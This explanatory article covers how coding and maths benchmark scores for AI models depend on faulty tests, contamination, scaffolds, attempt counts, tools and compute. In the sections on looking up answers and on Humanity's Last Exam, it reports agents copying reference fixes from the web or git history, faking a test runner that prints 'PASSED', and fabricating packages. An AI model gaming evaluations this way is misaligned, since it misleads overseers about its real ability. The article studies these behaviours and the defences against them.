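Suppose a contest had 100 people rated 2,400, 300 rated 2,000 and 600 rated 1,600. The formula predicts that a model rated 2,000 would finish behind 91 people in the first group, 150 in the second and 55 in the third, which puts it in about 297th place. If the model came 101st instead, its rating for this contest would be about 2,350. Evaluators average over several contests because one contest gives only a rough estimate.

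Unlike a percentage, a rating takes the difficulty of the contest into account. But it is based on rankings that also depend on speed and on penalties for failed submissions, and the evaluator has to decide how to count these for a model that writes a program in a minute and can write a thousand at once. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rating of 1,807 for a version of o1 trained for contests. The same model reached 2,214 when it generated many candidate programs and OpenAI's software chose which ones to submit. Ratings from different papers can therefore differ by 400 points even when the models are the same.

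### Inside a SWE-bench task

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or request, called an issue, that someone posted about one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's developers later resolved. In one task, the bug is that Django, a framework for building websites, accepts usernames that end in a line break. This happens because two of its checks use a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break.

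The model gets the issue text and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. It has to find the right file among thousands and change it. The developers' fix, which the benchmark keeps as a reference solution, replaces `$` with `\Z`, a symbol that matches only at the very end of the string.

The harness then runs two groups of hidden tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and must pass after the change. One of them checks that Django rejects a username ending in a line break. The second group consists of regression tests, which pass on the old code and must still pass after the change. These check, for example, that Django still accepts ordinary usernames. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

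The harness marks the model's code by running tests, not by comparing it with the reference solution. A fix that behaves correctly can still fail, because the tests often favour the reference solution. The project's developers wrote them to check their own change and had no reason to allow for other fixes.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified that August. It rated 196 of them as taking less than 15 minutes to fix and 45 as taking more than an hour. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 with the best open-source scaffold of the time.

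### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI ran its model o3 on every task 64 times, and at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

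In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail of the original fix that was not in the issue. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to produce diagrams that take type hints into account. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, which the original developers created. A model that solves the problem without using that name fails before the tests start.

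In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't ask for. In SymPy, the Python algebra library, one change had fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. Nobody audited the other 362, but tests that reject correct fixes are probably much rarer among them, since o3 kept passing. The audit would also have missed tests so weak that a bad fix passes, because o3 would have passed those tasks every time and the engineers would never have seen them.

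METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers to review fixes that had passed the tests for 95 of the tasks. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four would have rejected many of the fixes. A maintainer can reject working code for its style, so this doesn't show that the tests were wrong in each case, but a pass on SWE-bench Verified clearly doesn't mean that a project could use the code.

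If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score above 83.6%. But in September 2026 Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. That leaves 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It could have reproduced the original fixes from its training data, looked them up online, or become good at predicting what unstated details a project's developers would want.

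Looking up the fix can't be the whole explanation. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 492 of the tasks with network access only to the model. The model passed 458, which must include at least 40 of the faulty tasks.

### Evidence that models had seen the fixes

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them, again from Django, requires a new setting named edit_only, although the task description doesn't explicitly specify it. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

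The company then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short excerpt of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's text and fix when given only its ID.

GPT-5 had access to the reference solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. These cases show that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model had been exposed to, so nobody can correct the scores for this exposure or tell which developer's models gained most from it.

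### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. People had added written requirements to each of Pro's 731 public tasks so that solutions would not fail the tests over unstated details. The same questioning procedure had revealed fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified.

The recommendation lasted five months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks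 that the filter had passed.

Some tests required details that the task description didn't state, as in SWE-bench Verified, and some descriptions contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specifies one space but whose hidden test requires two. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Because some faults lower scores and others raise them, a reader can't correct a published score by assuming that 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass. The best models were already passing 80.3%, more than would be possible if that were true.

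Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI reported broken tasks without saying which ones they were, so other developers couldn't recalculate their scores leaving those tasks out.

A repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. It removed 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391. Together these make up 66% of the tasks, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the team counted every task in which it changed a file. In 223 of them it changed only the files that control the marking, for example to stop the harness from running a whole project's tests and using up the computer's memory.

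The team kept the hidden tests almost entirely unchanged and rewrote the descriptions. A task from vuls, a security scanner, involves an application with an unreadable name. The old description led models to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The new description says to drop the ".app" ending. To check that a new description was sufficient, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from it.

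Every system tested earlier had failed the vuls task, but all five systems tested on the repaired version solved it. Claude Opus 5 fails only four of the 642 remaining tasks, a score of 99.4%. Faults in the benchmark apparently caused most of the failures that had looked like limits of the models. The models may also have scored higher because they remembered the original fixes, which were public before these models existed.

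### Looking up the answer during the test

A coding agent can run commands on the test computer and can often reach the web, and it may find the original fix in either place. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) measured how much this matters at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models.

Jain had a model read the logs of all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. In Cursor's copies of the tasks, this history, which records all changes to the code, still included the later change that fixed the bug. Jain then deleted the history and blocked network access except for downloading software packages.

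| Model, SWE-bench Pro | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 400 tasks, but it lost only about 100 successes when it could no longer do so. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without help, or from memory. Dan and colleagues saw something similar with another model, which had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. It still passed 237 of those after they blocked the site.

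The effect varies enough between models to change their order. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% with open access but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% under restrictions. Cursor has an interest in the conclusion because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its own model had the largest drop in the study.

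Agents can still get credit they haven't earned when the network is blocked. The original SWE-bench Pro harness ran the tests on the same virtual computer the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the Python program there with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full credit without touching the project's code. Some real agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one instead. Version 2 therefore copies only the agent's code changes into a fresh environment and runs the tests there.

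### What the scaffold adds

A model can't edit files by itself. The scaffold sends it the task, runs the commands the model writes, returns their output, and repeats this until the model signals that it has finished. mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, does little more than run the model's commands. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex add special tools for searching and editing, long instructions, and ways of shortening the conversation when it no longer fits in the model's input.

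Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% with Anthropic's own scaffold. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 64.9% with mini-SWE-agent. The newer model's gain is about 12 points when both models use mini-SWE-agent, but only about one point when its score is compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on Anthropic's scaffold.

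Newer studies find smaller effects. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically reversed the result on 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. On the larger set of easier tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. Many earlier studies ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, and Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single runs on SWE-bench Verified differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points by chance.

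Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 15 points, however, and the scaffold can still have a large effect on particular models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, partly because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when it reached the response length limit in the middle of a step. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

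Stronger models seem to depend less on the scaffold. Dan and colleagues tested three open models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro V2. The scores of the two stronger models varied by 0.9 and 1.7 points, and those of the weakest, Inkling, by 7.5. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handle a series of requests in the same project. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 29 points there when moved from mini-SWE-agent to Codex, while GPT-5.6 scored the same in mini-SWE-agent and one of the alternatives. The scaffold is therefore a bigger problem for comparing scores from 2024 and 2025, when models were weaker, than for comparing the best models of late 2026.

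### Missing tasks and computer limits

OpenAI ran o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later used all 500, while Epoch uses 484.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on the 477 tasks it ran, which is about 357 solved. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. GPT-5 would have scored 71.4% on all 500 if it had failed the 23 missing tasks and 76.0% if it had solved them. It needed to solve 16 of the 23 to stay ahead of Claude, which is roughly what its average would predict, so the order of the two models depended on tasks that OpenAI did not run.

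Scores also depend on the computer that runs the test. An agent may install large software packages or run a project's full set of tests, and the system stops it if it exceeds its memory limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the same model scored six points higher with the most computing resources than with the least. On SWE-bench, Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that five times as much memory added only 1.54 points. The project repairs in SWE-bench usually take less memory than the heavier tasks in Terminal-Bench.

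Papers seldom give these limits, but *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the AI safety non-profit CAIS, reports 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 100 minutes for each task. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time in 78 of its 642 attempts. In 65 of those 78, the unfinished work still passed the tests.

### One scaffold for all, or the best one for each

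An evaluator can run every model in the same scaffold or give each model the one that suits it best. CAIS ran every model in a simple scaffold named Terminus-2 and compared its results with those the developers had reported for the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | Reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
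| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 points in the common scaffold. CAIS also blocked the main ways of finding the original fixes, which may explain some of the difference between its figures and the developers'. But even within CAIS's own runs, OpenAI's models gained 4 to 15 points from Codex.

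Running every model in the same scaffold shows which does better when everything else is equal. Researchers need this comparison to tell whether a new training method helped. SWE-bench has a separate ranking in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent. But every scaffold suits some models better than others. OpenAI's models may do badly in Terminus-2 because they have learned to work with Codex's tools, and a customer who uses Codex would never see that weakness.

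Testing each model in its best scaffold measures how well the complete product works, which is what a buyer wants to know. Someone judging whether a model is dangerous also needs this score, because a weak scaffold can hide an ability. But the evaluator can no longer tell whether a good result is due to the model or to the software around it. Epoch AI adds that adapting the scaffold to each model can turn into tuning it to the test.

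Published tables sometimes mix the two approaches. One example is *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its table lists the best result from three scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6, the best from two scaffolds for each of two open models, and the scores OpenAI reported for its own models. Cognition tried to reproduce one of the OpenAI scores and got a slightly lower result in all three scaffolds it used. Taking the best of several runs also favours models that get more runs. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has a chance error of 1.5 points, the best of the three will be about 1.3 points too high on average.

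## The number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools behind a score

A model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times, and the evaluator has to turn them into one score. Averaged pass@1 is the share of attempts that are correct. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct. Majority vote, often written cons@k for "consensus", grades only the most frequent answer. Best-of-n selection grades only the answer that a program picks from *n* attempts without seeing the reference answer.

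Suppose a model answers the three items on a test correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. To keep the example simple, all its wrong answers to a given item are the same, and a tied vote counts as wrong.

| Item | One attempt | Majority vote over 64 attempts | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Medium | 60% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| Hard | 10% | nearly 0% | 99.9% |
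| Average | 53% | 64% | nearly 100% |

Voting helps on items that the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. It works better when the wrong answers differ. If the model's wrong answers to the hard item were spread evenly over 90 different numbers, the correct answer would usually get the most votes even if the model gave it in only 10% of attempts. The score from best-of-64 selection depends on the program that chooses the answer. A program that chose at random would score 53%, and one that always recognised a correct answer would match pass@64.

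A user who doesn't know the answers can get the single-attempt result by asking once. If the answers are short enough to compare, the user can get the majority-vote result by asking 64 times and taking the most common answer, which requires 64 times the computation. Best-of-n requires a program that is good at choosing among the answers. The user can get the pass@64 result only when correct answers are easy to check, as with a program that has a thorough set of tests or a proof in Lean. Otherwise, if about six of the 64 answers to a hard item are correct, the user can't tell which ones.

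Producing a correct answer in one of many attempts can be much easier than identifying which attempt is correct. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions, on HumanEval. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 77.5%. Choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token gave a score of 44.5%, only about a sixth of the possible gain from 37.7% to 77.5%.

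Selecting an answer from many attempts worked better in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced the reasoning model o1. The paper reports three accurate scores for o1 on the AIME 2024 contest: an average of 74% with one attempt, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program trained for the purpose ranked 1,000 attempts.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make exactly *k* attempts at each item and see whether any is correct, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead make *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *c* that are correct. Their estimate for the item is

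pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

and the benchmark score is the average over all items. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* attempts picked at random include no correct one.

If two of five attempts are correct and *k* is 2, three of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, which is averaged pass@1. Chen and colleagues show that treating the observed success rate as the true one gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. In the example with *k* = 2, the observed rate is 40%, so that method gives 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

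Some teams make 200 attempts per problem, and others make fewer. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, a code model, made 200 attempts with open models but only 20 with models they accessed through a provider. Both numbers give the right score on average, but the estimate from 20 attempts is less precise.

Scores also depend on the temperature. For one of Chen and colleagues' smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes each attempt worse on average but the set more varied. An evaluator who calculates both scores from one set of attempts will therefore understate at least one of them.

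### What repeated attempts show

The number of attempts can change which model leads. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives results on 290 FrontierMath problems for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can search the web.

| Attempts per problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
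| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

GPT-5 scores higher than ChatGPT Agent with one or two attempts and lower with four or more. These gaps are small, but comparing GPT-5's score for one attempt with ChatGPT Agent's for 16 would show a 20-point lead for ChatGPT Agent.

Pass@k helps show which problems a model can solve at all. GPT-5 gained less with each doubling of the attempts, and Epoch AI estimated that the model's score would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. GPT-5 may still be able to solve some of these problems, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would usually fail all 100.

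This use of pass@k makes sense only if answers are hard to guess, as they are in FrontierMath. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model guessing at random would score about 90% at pass@8.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025 a dispute broke out over a chart that mixed two of these methods. Elon Musk's company xAI had just announced its Grok 3 models. Its *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, held a week before the announcement, by majority vote over 64 attempts. The chart compared the Grok 3 models with OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, but showed only a single-attempt score for o3-mini. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures.

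| Model, AIME 2025 | One attempt | Majority vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |

With one attempt each, o3-mini comes first and Grok 3 last. With voting for the Grok models only, the order is exactly reversed.

LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces the public argument over Grok 3's benchmark results. Boris Power of OpenAI alleged that the Grok team had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and wrote that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used".

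Babuschkin had a point, because OpenAI's charts also put majority-vote scores next to single-attempt scores, with a shaded section on top of some bars. But according to Data Phoenix, OpenAI used majority voting for its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini was better even without it. xAI used majority voting for its own new models and not for the competitor's, which made its models look better than they were. Power's claim was too broad, at least for the Grok 3 family. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, without extra computing, beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

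Readers could easily miss what the shading meant. Two months earlier, *OpenAI's o3*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, had called it a commonly missed detail of OpenAI's charts. On Grok 3, Interconnects added that nobody could tell how much computing each bar represented without exact details. A commentator in the dispute who posts as Teortaxes made the same complaint about OpenAI. A single attempt at high effort may use far more computing than another model's single attempt, although both scores are labelled pass@1.

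### Reasoning effort and output limits

OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini in January 2025 and let developers choose between low, medium and high reasoning effort. At higher settings the model writes a longer chain of thought. In mathematics, o3-mini roughly matched o1-mini at low effort and o1 at medium effort. At high effort it beat both, scoring 83.6% on AIME 2024. ChatGPT used medium effort by default, so most people used a weaker setting than the one that produced the highest score.

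These labels don't correspond to fixed amounts of computing. *Reasoning in High Gear* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many tokens each level uses, and another company's "high" may refer to a different amount. Researchers who run a model themselves can control the length of its reasoning more directly, either by stopping it at a set point and making the model answer, or by inserting the word "Wait" when it is about to finish so that it continues.

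An output limit, unlike the effort setting, ends the response even if the model is still working. The harness then normally marks the item as wrong because it finds no final answer. The 1,024 tokens that were enough for most GSM8K problems in Verma's experiment are far too few for reasoning models on hard problems. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath with a budget of 100,000 tokens per problem, which it exceeded on 3% of the problems. With ten times the budget, it never ran out and scored 29%. The cut-offs can explain at most three points of this four-point gain, and the rest may well be chance.

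Limits on response length penalise models that write more. Suppose model A solves 90% of problems when it can finish, and model B, which writes less, solves 80%. If the limit cuts off a fifth of A's responses, regardless of difficulty, and none of B's, A scores 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is below B's 80%. The actual loss is probably smaller, because models tend to write most on problems they would often have got wrong anyway.

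For the same reason, the evaluator can't leave out the unfinished items. A's score would then cover only the problems that it could finish quickly, while B's would include the hard ones. Counting unfinished responses as errors is fairer and matches what a user with the same limit would get. But the evaluator should report how many responses were unfinished, as Epoch AI did, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects the model or the limit.

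The rules for the current version of FrontierMath are meant to avoid such losses. Epoch AI allows 1,000,000 tokens per problem, including those the model reads. Once the model has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message.

Time limits have a similar effect on agents. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 15 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2 when given three to five times as long. But larger limits don't help every model equally. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI (2025) reports that a larger context window of 256,000 tokens raised o4-mini's score by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%.

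### What each answer costs

Cost per task is a single measure that reflects the number of attempts, the length of the reasoning and the price of the model. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, made reporting this cost prominent. In each puzzle, the model is given a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

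ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested o1 with the same harness it used for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made the prompts and marking comparable, but o1 generated extra reasoning before each answer. For o3, the foundation published a chart of scores against costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils o3, its most advanced reasoning model yet* reports that o3 scored 75.7% with standard computing and 87.5% with more.

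Those last 12 points were expensive. Some of o3's answers cost more than $1,000 each, according to Galois' *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics*. OpenAI then charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o output, so $1,000 would have bought 100 million tokens. Someone who saw only the 87.5% could have assumed that ordinary use of o3 would give similar results.

High costs also make scores hard to check. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus quotes ARC Prize's Mike Knoop on a later test of o3 at high effort. The model repeatedly ran out of time, and fewer than half of the tasks had returned a result when the budget of more than $50,000 was spent. Outsiders therefore could not confirm the December result. Marcus treats this as a failure to replicate it, but the evidence is weaker than that because unfinished runs don't show what the model would have scored.

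Cost figures help a buyer decide whether a higher score is worth paying for. If model A solves 80 of 100 tasks for $10 and model B solves 84 for $500, B's four extra solutions cost more than $120 each. The buyer could instead run A five times on every task and take a majority vote, for $50. Such comparisons go out of date when prices change, so it helps to report token counts as well. Lambert says evaluators rarely control token budgets when they compare models, even though using more tokens generally raises the score.

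### Python and web search

Tools can change what a test measures. AIME contestants work without calculators, so if a problem asks how many whole numbers below 100,000 meet some condition, they have to find a pattern or a clever way to count. A model with Python can instead write a short loop that checks every number.

o4-mini had Python when it scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, and OpenAI reported 98.4% for o3 under the same conditions, both with a single attempt. A majority vote over eight attempts gave 100% for both. The company acknowledged that access to a computer makes the contest meaningfully easier, and wrote that the results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access". The 99.5% therefore shows how well o4-mini combines mathematics with programming, and it can't be set against the Grok 3 or o3-mini scores from February.

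The effect of tools can be much larger on problems that need heavy calculation. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark, and found that o4-mini's score dropped from 74% to 38% without tools. On such a test, a weaker model with tools could easily beat a better one without them.

On Humanity's Last Exam, tools such as web search can supply specialist facts that a model lacks. Scientific American reports that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools, while Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several agents work on a question, scored 44.4%. Heavy cost $300 a month and the regular version $30. A system like Heavy submits one answer, so its score can count as a single attempt even though several agents contributed.

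A model with web search can also find the answer to a problem online. For its tests on Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI blocked sites where it had seen models cheat. It also had a second model read every attempt, and counted an attempt as wrong if it had used a page written to give the exact answer. Most of the attempts rejected this way involved problems whose solutions were on several websites unrelated to the exam. The rules allowed models to use textbooks and papers that happened to contain the answer, so deciding which attempts to reject was partly a matter of judgement.

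Scores obtained with web search are also harder to reproduce. OpenAI warned that outside developers might get different results because its API and ChatGPT used different search systems, and that the search settings could change over time. The web itself will also have changed if an evaluator repeats the test a year later.

### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over test conditions in this period involved almost all of these factors. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025).

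*Nobody's Perfect* quotes Epoch AI's possible explanations for the gap between its o3 score and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing, and the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. The model was different too. In Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI says the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and practical use. ARC Prize confirmed that the released version was a different model from the one it had tested earlier, and that all its computing levels were smaller than that earlier version.

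The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set includes the earlier 180. The released model scored 10% on 290 problems, so it solved about 29. Even if all 29 were among the 180, it would have solved only 16% of those, well below 25%. Differences in the model and the amount of computing must then account for the rest, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two because it never released the December version.

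Critics also objected to OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. The company had funded the benchmark and had access to part of it that other developers lacked. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership, and that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about it. OpenAI's involvement is a good reason to want an independent test, but it does not easily explain the drop from 25% to 10%, since both versions of o3 came from OpenAI.

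A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt at high effort with Python, next to a chart of results without tools. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* contrasts this with the 11% Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI's scaffold also lets models run Python, so Python access alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later said that OpenAI's result involved far longer reasoning than users could get. The 32% may accurately measure what the model could do under those conditions, but customers could not have reproduced them.

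### What a 2026 announcement disclosed

By 2026 some announcements included more of this information. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) examines the results that xAI published with Grok 4.6 in August. The table covers four models on ten benchmarks and lists each model's effort level. According to a footnote, the scores for other companies' models are the best that those companies or public sources had reported. Competitors' models have the highest score on seven of the ten benchmarks, so this rule did not make Grok look like the winner.

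The table shows the effort settings and the general origin of the scores, which is more than many readers got from the Grok 3 chart. But the footnote doesn't give the number of attempts, the token limits or the tools behind each score. Choosing the best published result for each competitor can also mix results from different conditions in one column.

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found the same mixture in announcements from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic a few weeks later. Google and Meta published notes on where their competitors' scores came from, but Marie found very little information about prompts, tools and sampling. On AutomationBench, a benchmark for agents, Anthropic listed 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta listed 50.3% and 46.7% for the same models. Claude leads in both tables, but a reader who took Claude's score from Anthropic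 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by almost 20 points.

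## Prompts, evaluation software and model hosting

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard ran lm-evaluation-harness, while Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators published with the test. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the leaderboard's team looked for the cause by running both programs and a third, Stanford's HELM, on the same models and questions.

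All three programs put five solved examples before each question and letter the options A to D. Their prompts differ only slightly. The original code and HELM start with a line that names the subject, such as US foreign policy, and lm-evaluation-harness leaves it out but adds the word "Choices:" before the options. The bigger difference is in how each program decides which option the model chose:

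- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest.
- HELM takes the token that the model generates. If the model's most probable next token is some other word, the answer is wrong, even if the right letter is more probable than the other three.
- lm-evaluation-harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text of the option.

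| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code and trails it by 3.9 with lm-evaluation-harness. The full-answer rule raises the weakest model in the table from chance level to eight points above it. The original code and HELM give almost the same scores, probably because a model given five examples nearly always continues with a letter. The full-answer rule is therefore the most likely cause of the gap, although the team didn't test the small differences in the prompts separately. Volunteers then changed lm-evaluation-harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face re-ran the leaderboard.

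Even the treatment of white space can affect scores. One user complained that the leaderboard listed SuperPlatty-30B, a model built on LLaMA, at 59.2 instead of 66.1. Hugging Face replied that LLaMA models handle white space differently from others and that the earlier version of the harness had disadvantaged them.

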